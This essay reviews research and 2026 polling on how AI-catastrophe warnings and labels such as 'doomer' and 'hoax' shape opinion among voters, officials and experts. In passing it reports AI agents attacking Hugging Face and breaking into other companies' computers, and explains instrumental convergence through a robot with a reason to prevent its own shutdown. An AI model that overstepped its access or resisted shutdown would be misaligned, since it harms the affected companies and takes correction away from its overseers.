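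This removes most of the conflict with the Oxford experiment, which compared people who read about extinction with people who didn't. A message about extinction can raise worry compared with no message and still be less effective than one about people's children.

Trippenbach and colleagues introduce the test as a way to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, but nobody in the test had the chance to do either. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to action. People who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

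The paper's title contrasts catastrophic messages with concrete ones, but the results don't quite fit that division. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a plainly catastrophic subject, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. They did better than messages about inequality and mental health, which are much closer to daily life, although one unpopular message accounted for much of mental health's low score. Perhaps people can picture a bomb or a plague but not a machine with goals of its own.

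An experiment on vividness fits this explanation. Researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of several harms from AI, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the others used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but the single-victim stories raised it somewhat more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about someone killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one that described a hypothetical future event. So a warning about the future can be concrete, although it is hard to write a warning about human extinction that follows a single victim.

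Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for stricter rules to prevent catastrophes. That could work if, for instance, parents who worry about chatbots support outside testing that also catches more dangerous faults. But people who worry about jobs may ask for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop an AI from escaping control. Opponents could also accuse campaigners of hiding their real concern, which might damage their reputation for honesty more than the word "doomer" does.

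Engagious recommends a compromise after its focus groups in the summer of 2026. It says one story works with both conservatives and liberals. The story starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moves to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and mentions catastrophe only at the end. A speaker can follow this order without concealing anything. Nobody has compared it with the reverse order in a randomised experiment, so the benefit could come from the story's content rather than the position of the catastrophe.

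### Believing it and not acting on it

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues. About 2% thought it likely and did name AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. Another 4% or so named AI without thinking extinction likely, or roughly one in eighteen of the remaining 73%. Given the rounding, the two shares could well be the same, so expecting AI to end the human race seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters called it a leading issue.

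This is hard to explain if the main obstacle is disbelief. These voters may give a pollster an alarming answer without having thought about it much, or they may think nothing they do will help. They may also expect the end to be far enough away that rent and health care matter more for now. In any of these cases, a more frightening warning could raise the 27% and leave the 6% unchanged.

Whether apocalyptic wording "works" therefore depends on which outcome a campaigner wants, and the same person can respond differently on each. In the Oxford experiment, fear was best for raising estimates of the danger but no better than hope at winning support for an agency. When people choose which message would move them, they pick jobs and children over extinction, and the poll suggests that even those who already expect extinction rarely treat it as a priority.

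### Messages meant to calm people

Some organisations regard fear of extinction as an obstacle. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide for campaigners concerned about biased AI in policing, health insurance and child welfare. The institute advises them to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then add that AI isn't aware or conscious like humans are. In interviews and focus groups, this explanation seemed to reassure people who had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The conversation then moved on to what humans could do with the technology.

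The guide draws on a large sample, but little of the research addressed fear of extinction. Between July 2022 and March 2023, FrameWorks Institute ran three online experiments with 7,867 American adults in total, in which some people read a short message about how AI works and the bias in it, and others read none. The evidence that the definition calms fears of a takeover comes mainly from 36 people in six focus groups and two rounds of 50 short interviews, with no comparison group. In a pilot survey of 250 people, everyone read some version of the definition, and 21% said afterwards that their understanding of AI had changed.

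Whether this reassurance is justified depends on why people were afraid. Anyone who feared AI only because they thought it was becoming conscious is better off without that bad reason for fear. But the main arguments for AI risk don't require consciousness, so someone who stops worrying because AI "isn't conscious" may have been reassured by an irrelevant fact. A chess program beats everyone who plays against it without being aware of anything, and the worry is about a system that pursues a harmful goal just as effectively.

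The FrameWorks Institute wants existential fear kept in the background so that people can think about harms to poor and minority communities. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest this may be unnecessary, since reading about AI catastrophe did not clearly reduce concern about present harms.

### What climate warnings add

The debate over whether frightening messages backfire is older for climate change than for AI. In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published two experiments in which dire messages about global warming increased scepticism among people who strongly believed that the world is just. They argued that a disaster that strikes the innocent contradicts this belief, and that people can protect the belief by doubting the disaster. The same could easily happen with warnings about AI, since an AI disaster that killed every child on Earth would be about as unjust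 as anything could be.

Their experiments were small, though, with fewer than 150 people in total. The result also depends on two kinds of people reacting differently, and Gelman's arithmetic shows that establishing such a difference takes a very large sample. Without a large replication, the finding is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis about some listeners, and it doesn't show that dire messages reduce belief in general.

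In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and many colleagues published a much larger study, which tested eleven ways of engaging people with climate change on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The effects were small and varied by outcome. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information the most, but other approaches did more for belief in climate change and support for climate policy. None of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several led them to do less. The negative message therefore made people more willing to share information but not to put in more effort, which is much the same pattern as in the studies of AI.

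Even a personal message that stirs strong feelings may have limited effects. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test in which American parents read letters about climate change from an imagined person in the future. The letters could increase emotional engagement, but their other effects were clearly limited, and a letter from the parent's own future child did little more than one from a stranger. The results also tentatively suggest that describing a good future and a bad one in the same letter makes the good one seem less achievable. If so, a warning about AI that moves from extinction to paradise might weaken the hopeful part.

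### Religious audiences and messengers

A secular critic who compares a warning to the Last Judgement is dismissing it, but a churchgoer may not take the comparison as an insult. Bingaman and colleagues cite earlier national surveys in which religious Americans had less positive views of AI than other Americans, so a minister who preaches about AI's dangers may be telling many in the congregation what they already suspect.

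No experiment seems to have tested a warning about AI catastrophe from a member of the clergy. The closest evidence again concerns the climate. After Pope Francis published his 2015 encyclical on the environment, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues showed some Americans a picture of him before asking about climate change. Those who saw it were somewhat more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was stronger among Republicans. This offers some hope that religious leaders can reach people who distrust scientists or technology executives. However, people can regard something as a moral issue without thinking it likely, and few clergy are as well known as a pope.

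Religious language could also backfire with believers who take it literally. The political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found that Americans who believe in the Second Coming were less likely to support government action on climate change, even after accounting for factors such as party. They suggest that people who expect the world to end anyway see less point in paying to protect its distant future. Such a believer might agree that AI is the beast of Revelation and conclude that the matter is in God's hands. This reasoning may apply less to AI, though, because most warnings about it concern the next few years.

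A researcher could test this by giving religious and non-religious people the same warning in plain or biblical language, attributed at random to a pastor or a computer scientist. The pastor's version should say that people can still prevent the catastrophe, because otherwise a religious reader might reasonably take it for a prophecy.

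## Political leaders' use of the labels and public opinion in 2026

Before September 2026, the people who called AI risk a cult or a hoax were mostly investors and commentators, and occasionally a White House adviser. That month, less than two months before the midterm elections, the president joined the attacks. Polls of Americans about AI from the same weeks are the best available test of whether labels from political leaders change opinion, but not a very good one, because the public was also hearing the warnings that had provoked the attacks.

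### Who said what in September

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September started the argument. Coxon accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reports, and the warning spread quickly through Washington. The podcast *All-In* responded early. Its hosts are technology investors, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that they spent much of their next episode, around 11 September, portraying the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

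By 12 September, Amodei had published his essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown.

Trump responded on 14 September by posting that the danger was "a HOAX" and by telephoning Jensen Huang during Huang's live interview at the podcast's summit. The audience gave Trump a raucous welcome. Scribner quotes him as saying "The robots will not be taking over" and "The whole thing is a hoax."

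By the next day, an account for the Defense Department's chief technology officer had posted the department's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Sacks said that organisations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 16 September, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". A day later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy in images made for social media.

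The campaign then focused on Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that had begun circulating in the White House that week, which they describe in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to some effective altruists' concern about shrimp suffering. The memo names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, although he has insisted that he isn't a member. A senior official told the reporters that, months earlier, the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because "Dario's a little too weird".

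News reports mix political leaders' own labels with the reporters' descriptions. Trump said "hoax", but "doomers" is Scribner's word for the people Trump attacked. Curi and Caputo use "doomerism" and "cultish" to summarize what Trump's allies and the memo were trying to convey, and don't quote either word from the memo. The distinction matters for predicting effects because anyone who accepts that the danger is a "hoax" should worry less about it. The attacks on effective altruism and Amodei are about people, so a Republican could agree with all of them and still think AI might kill everyone.

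### How a party cue works

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about which position its supporters should take. Someone who has never thought much about AI but agrees with Trump on most things can save effort by treating his view as a reasonable guess at what they would think after studying the issue. People in the other party can take the same signal as a reason to hold the opposite view. But a cue can only change an opinion if the person hears it and knows which party it comes from, and it works best on people who don't have a firm view.

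If Trump's attacks worked as party cues, Republicans should have become less worried about AI after 14 September, Democrats should have stayed the same or become more worried, and the gap between the parties should have widened.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a February and March survey that asked 1,330 citizens whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than in any other area. The centre suggests this may be because the issue is new and has no established party lines.

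Even so, 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI, a gap of 65 points. In the same survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. Some of the difference between these gaps is unavoidable, since a question about Harris and Trump invites people to support their own candidate. But it shows how much further opinion on AI regulation could divide if voters came to see the issue as being for or against Trump. Basu reports that people inside the AI companies feared that warnings about catastrophe would become "coded as anti-Trump politics".

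Neither party had a clear advantage on AI either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a *New York Times*/Siena poll from mid-September in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. Two weeks later, another pollster found the parties roughly level, with 23% trusting the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

### Whether Republicans got the message

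Many Republicans seem not to have known what Trump thought about AI, or not to have made up their minds about it. The evidence is a one-page results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), from a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. The sheet doesn't name the pollster, so readers can't check the firm's record. The margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
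|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump as president | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 3% | 28% | 9% |

Most Republicans approved of Trump, but fewer than half approved of his handling of AI. Only 18% disapproved, and the largest group wasn't sure. Over a quarter thought he put safety first, although he had called the danger a hoax one or two days earlier. Democrats were much more certain, and nearly all disapproved. Trump's opponents may have been using his position as a guide in those days, if anyone was.

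The confusion is understandable. In May, according to Basu, the White House was worried enough by Anthropic's Mythos model to consider checking powerful systems before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected to the proposed 90-day review, and Trump weakened it. Republicans had also just heard Musk, who had worked for Trump the year before, ask for a slowdown. Two days is also a short time for a message to reach people who don't follow politics closely.

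The name "effective altruism" can only work as a cue for people who recognise it. None of the September polls seems to have measured how many Americans had heard of the movement or disliked it. The memo's lines about shrimp and foreigners make sense as an attempt to tie an unfamiliar name to things that conservatives already dislike. But the adviser wrote the memo with Trump in mind, so it is evidence of what his allies wanted people to think and not of what voters heard.

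Effective altruism is easy to portray as a left-wing movement. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left, and quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", though his complaint was that people were using this rhetoric to push the military around. However, Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and calls effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and dangerous, so dislike of the movement may not depend on party.

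The attacks could also make effective altruism better known without making it disliked. A useful poll would therefore ask whether people have heard of effective altruism before asking what they think of it. It should also ask whether they have heard of a made-up movement, because some people claim to have heard of things that don't exist.

### The September polls by party

Of the September polls, the Public First poll for *Politico* addresses extinction most directly. According to Landymore's breakdown by 2024 vote, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity. Some 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause development, while 40% and 28%, respectively, preferred to continue because of the potential benefits. About 17% of all adults were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, and the share was the same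 among Trump and Harris voters.

Two later polls found larger differences. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks "very serious" in a survey for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published on 8 October.

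| Dates in September | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 (Landymore) | At least a moderate chance AI destroys humanity | 70%* | 60%* | 10 |
| 13–15 (Landymore) | Pause AI development | 58%* | 44%* | 14 |
| 15–16 (*Trump and AI*) | Safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 (YouGov) | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 (Labow) | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

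An asterisk marks Harris and Trump voters, who are not quite the same people as Democrats and Republicans.

The gap in the last column was 7 to 14 points in the week of Trump's post and more than 20 afterwards, but this doesn't show that the campaign worked, because no two rows contain the same question. The "very serious" row counts only the most worried answer and leaves out people who see AI's risks as fairly serious. A gap can be much larger at the top of a scale than in the middle. It can also be smaller, as on the question where 17% of each camp were almost certain of the danger.

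People who worry about "AI's risks" or think AI is developing "too fast" may have something other than catastrophe in mind. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could think AI is moving too fast and still agree with Trump that robots won't take over.

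In the late-September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. This was the poll's closest question to AI risk. Labow reports similar shares in both parties, which disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. Two weeks after the president called the danger a hoax, the poll showed no sign that Republicans had stopped caring about control of AI. This is fairly good evidence that his remark did not have a large, quick effect, though people might want AI under human control on principle, without thinking that it is likely to escape.

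In the *Politico* poll, the gap over a pause (14 points) was larger than the gap over the danger (10 points). Sorting would produce this pattern, because Republicans who share the worry would be less willing to support a measure that their president opposes. But if Public First reached about 700 voters of each kind, the margin of error on each gap is around 5 points, so the two gaps could easily be the same size. Republicans also tend to dislike regulation in general, and they may have been reluctant to pause AI long before Trump spoke.

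Support for a pause depends heavily on the other options offered. Landymore reports that 48% of all adults supported a pause in *Politico*'s poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's survey, published on 30 September, offered four options for the pace of AI development. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that the public wants to slow AI but not stop it, and that most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. If a pollster offered only "pause" or "continue" in August and all four options in October, the change in options could sharply reduce support for a pause, even if Trump had no effect on opinion.

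### The same question asked twice

Forlini writes that hostility to AI "seems to have grown" since the administration began its campaign, and cites the *Politico* poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. But one poll can't show growth, because a pollster has to ask the same question before and after to measure a change. Public First also started its interviews for the poll the day before Trump's post.

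A few survey series track how views of AI differ by party or ideology over time, although none has one wave in August and another in October. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in Pew Research Center surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025, members of the two parties were equally likely to say so. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026, but by ideology rather than party. Axios (2026) reported in May that people's opinions of OpenAI had come to depend much more on their party.

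| What people rated | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew) | Republicans about 15 points higher (2021 and 2023) | Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% (2025) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | Liberals 42%, conservatives 45% (2023) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (2026) |
| OpenAI's reputation score (Axios) | Republicans 1 point higher (2024) | Republicans 12 points higher (2026) |

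The YouGov series is the most useful because it is about extinction. When YouGov (2023) put such a question to 20,810 adults in April of that year, asking how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. A before-and-after comparison of liberals and conservatives takes one subtraction for each group and then another between the groups:

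(61 − 42) − (44 − 45) = 19 − (−1) = 20 points.

The gap therefore moved by 20 points, from conservatives being slightly more worried to liberals being much more worried. That fits the prediction of a widening gap but not the prediction about Republicans, because nearly all of the movement came from liberals. A survey with 400 conservatives would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so conservatives' worry could have fallen slightly, but probably not by much.

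Conservatives' worry barely changed, but it might have risen by 19 points, as liberals' did, if leaders they trust had not played the danger down. Both groups lived through the same three years, with the same new models and the same warnings. On that assumption, those leaders made conservatives' worry 20 points lower than it would have been. If conservatives would have stayed at 45% anyway, the leaders had almost no effect. The figures are consistent with either assumption.

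The groups fail the usual check on such an assumption, because they were not moving in parallel beforehand. In Pew's figures, Republicans had lost their 15-point lead in concern by 2025, more than a year before the "hoax" post. A separate YouGov survey from earlier in 2026 found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans worried that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Most of the 20-point shift in concern about extinction therefore probably happened before September, too early for the campaign to have caused it.

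Party cues may still have affected public opinion. Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a policy of rapid AI development, and people could have learned his position without hearing the word "doomer". Opinions about regulation changed at about the same time. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, probably in part because they distrusted the people running it. But Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was falling, so not all opinions moved toward Trump's position.

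The best hint of an effect in September comes from combining two polls that are not strictly comparable. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%. Taken at face value, these figures show that Democrats' views barely changed while the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast fell by 14 points, as the theory of party cues predicts.

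The samples may not be comparable, because NORC draws its panel at random while YouGov relies on volunteers. Only 2% of the May sample thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% in September, which may mean that the September poll reached more enthusiasts. The 14-point fall could therefore be real, partly real, or a result of differences in who answered.

A third poll shows that such a comparison can mislead even when both figures come from one pollster. In July YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, down from 71% in May. The share fell 12 points among Republicans, to 56%, and 9 points among Democrats, to 68%. However, overall opinion had apparently not changed. The three answers about speed add up to 100% in May but only 89% in July, so about 11% of people in July must have given some other answer, such as "not sure". Among those who picked one of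 the three speeds in July, 71% (63 out of 89) said "too quickly", the same share as in May.

The September survey for *The Economist* has a similar problem because it interviewed 1,401 registered voters (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), while other surveys in the same series sampled all adults. Registered voters are older and follow politics more closely, so a change between the two kinds of survey may reflect who was eligible to answer.

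### Too many causes in one month

Even if a pollster had asked Republicans the same question on 1 September and 1 October and found that they had become less worried, that would not show that the labels caused the change. In those weeks they also heard about a researcher resigning in alarm, the heads of competing companies asking for a slowdown, and AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. They also heard Trump argue that a slowdown would let China take the lead, which is a reason to oppose a pause regardless of the labels.

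These influences can cancel out in polls. Suppose, hypothetically, that the warnings raised Republicans' worry by 6 points, Trump's opposition to a slowdown lowered it by 4, and the word "hoax" lowered it by another 2. A poll would show no change, and people might conclude that none of these had any effect. If the warnings had raised worry by 10 points instead, worry would have risen by 4 overall, and commentators would have said that Trump's opposition and the word "hoax" backfired, even though together they lowered it by 6.

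British polling gives a rough idea of how warnings affect people whose party leader is not the American president. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry rose in Britain after the warnings of the same week. If the warnings also raised worry among American Republicans, but their overall level of worry held steady, something else must have offset the increase. However, one can't simply subtract the British change from the American one, because Britons have their own politics and news coverage, and some will have heard Trump's remarks and reacted against him.

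An experiment could separate the label from the cue. Researchers would randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to read a news story about Amodei's call for a slowdown in one of three versions:

| Version | What it adds about Trump |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | He opposes a slowdown because China would take the lead |
| 3 | The same, and he calls the danger a hoax |

Comparing the second version with the first would measure the effect of learning Trump's position and his reason for it, and comparing the third with the second would measure the effect of the word "hoax". Asking all respondents afterwards how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they support a pause would help to separate belief change from sorting. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 4-point effect among Republicans alone would take about 2,400 Republicans per version. Most would already have heard Trump's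 view, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers by party from two surveys, one in February and March and the other in June and July, that shared many questions. The first survey already found a 24-point gap between the parties on whether the government was doing too little, so a gap of that size after the campaign would not be new. A third survey with the same wording would show whether the gap has grown since the summer. It would also measure slower effects, which could easily have been absent from polls taken within about two weeks of Trump's post.

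## Officials, legislators and experts

Legislators who agree with a "doomer" can lose donors, endorsements and perhaps their seats, and researchers can lose the respect of colleagues who hand out jobs and grants, while voters risk very little. Many legislators and researchers also know the groups involved, so they learn less from an insult than a stranger would. One would therefore expect labels to change fewer beliefs among officials and experts than among the public, but to make officials and experts more careful about whom they are seen with.

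Some people in Washington distrusted effective altruists long before the administration's campaign against them. Politico's earlier report *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes a worry that the movement's tech industry funders wanted safety rules to protect leading companies from competition. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, told the reporter that the field does not often select "for diversity of America". Either complaint could make a senator reluctant to sponsor a bill that effective altruists had helped write, though neither bears on how likely a catastrophe is.

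### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
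| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Yann LeCun was already comparing "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion that spring, and Republican officials still moved towards regulation. But few township officials had probably heard the comparison, so this is weak evidence about its effect.

Democratic and Republican officials expected similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about what to do. This disagreement, like the party gap over a pause in September 2026, could reflect sorting or just Republicans' general dislike of regulation.

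Labels might have more influence on officials who don't feel able to judge for themselves. In the two surveys combined, 52% of officials said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they were. Officials in the first group have to rely on somebody else's judgement, and hearing that one adviser is a crank could lead them to trust another. The surveys can't show whether this happens, and they are now out of date. Most of the officials surveyed did not expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

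### Two camps among experts

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people who had worked or published in machine learning, and 111 answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own.

The camps overlap. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. This position is sensible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

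Many of the experts did not know the basic ideas behind the warnings. One of these is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals. A robot that has to water the plants can't do it after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and so does a robot with almost any other job. Only 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or heard only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

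Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. A larger difference appeared with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among experts who knew that term well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

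Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but scepticism could easily be the cause instead, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Fewer than one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those came from the fellowship that also funded the survey. These safety workers knew the terms and were very worried, so they alone could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern.

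These results fit a pattern in which experts who read the safety literature end up in one camp and those who don't end up in the other. A derogatory label could contribute to that split. A young researcher who has heard that only "doomers" discuss instrumental convergence may never look it up, and would then appear in Field's data as unfamiliar and unconcerned. A researcher who was busy with other work would appear the same way. Field did not vary any labels or ask whether respondents had encountered them, so the survey can't distinguish these two cases.

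The low response rate matters here too. If other researchers share Thomas Dietterich's objection to "doomer" questions, surveys of experts will miss the people who react most strongly to the word.

Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned passages: an explanation of the danger by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future, an older warning about several technologies, or a magazine article that mentioned no catastrophe. None of the passages clearly changed participants' views. Field thinks this shows how firmly people hold their positions, but only 87 people reached the experiment, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is larger than nearly every effect in this area of research.

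The written comments show more clearly how an expert dismisses a warning. One respondent complained that the reading had the smell of Ray Kurzweil's books, in which computers reach human intelligence once they have as many transistors as the brain has neurons. This is guilt by association, but it is also an argument, because a hardware trend may not continue or may not produce intelligence. When experts can give a reason along with the insult, it is hard to tell which one persuades people.

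### What the attack ads said in New York

Politicians who want AI rules can face organized political opposition as well as name-calling. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to run safety checks and publish the results. He intended it to prevent disasters that kill more than a hundred people or cause a billion dollars of damage. In 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm, had chosen him as its first target.

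Bores expected the group to avoid AI, because polls show that people want safety rules. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he told *Politico* in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Some of his supporters later said that the ads had avoided AI safety, which was only partly true.

| Date | Form | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Video ad | His AI law would do harm, and groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried back him |
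| January 2026 | TV and digital ad | He made money from technology for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency |
| March 2026 | Mailers | Bankman-Fried's associates support his campaign |
| June 2026 | TV ad | Corporate interests have "bought and sold" him |

The first ad opposed the RAISE Act but didn't tell voters that the danger was imaginary. According to the text in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, it said the law would "crush innovation", cost jobs and "fail to keep people safe", and called for a national policy instead. It also promised safer AI, which an ad ridiculing AI risk probably wouldn't do.

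The ad did use one of the labels. It showed a newspaper report that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended a fundraiser Bores co-hosted, then a picture of Bankman-Fried in an orange prison jumpsuit. The ad used the label to connect Bores with a criminal, and viewers could understand the picture without having heard of the movement. TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores* reports that the March mailers made the same connection, accusing him of taking more than $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network.

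Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, told *Politico* that Bores belonged to a "'doomer' ecosystem", a term its readers probably know. In its ads to voters, the group soon changed the subject to ICE, since Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company with an ICE contract. Bores says he never worked on that contract and left because he objected to it. By January, the group had spent nearly $120,000 on the first ad and $326,000 on the one about ICE (City & State, 2026). Vlasto explained that ICE would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary.

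The people with the most money at stake apparently doubted that mocking fears about AI would win votes in Manhattan. Their choice is informative because they could have run any ad they liked. But it is only a professional guess about one very Democratic district, and the same group might well use "doomer" in a Republican one.

Bores's rivals didn't call him an alarmist either, and competed with him over who would be tougher on the AI industry. In a June debate, Jack Schlossberg said Bores was "in the pocket of big tech", and Micah Lasher said he could regulate AI better because no big AI company backed him, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. They were referring to groups with ties to Anthropic that were spending heavily on Bores's behalf.

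### What the result can tell us

Lasher won the primary on 23 June by 39.1% to 35.0%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Groups that favour AI safety rules had spent $19.26 million to help Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $8.15 million to stop him.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Voters had to choose between the law's author and one of its sponsors, so the result was not a defeat for AI regulation, and even a landslide would have revealed little about their views on AI.

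The result also doesn't show that the attacks worked. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that observers expected Lasher to win, and that he had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, along with $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Some people think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, also noted that his support grew after the attacks began. But his allies spent $19 million, more than twice as much as his enemies, which helped make him better known in those months, and nobody can separate the effect of that spending from the effect of the backlash.

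### What other politicians may have learned

The attacks may have been aimed less at Manhattan's voters than at legislators elsewhere. Adam Billen, also of Encode AI, argued that the first ad showed politicians what would make them a target, and the second showed how much being targeted would hurt. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in an informal group of about 20 state lawmakers interested in technology, told *Politico*, "It's terrifying." She also said the pressure had made the group's members more eager to help each other.

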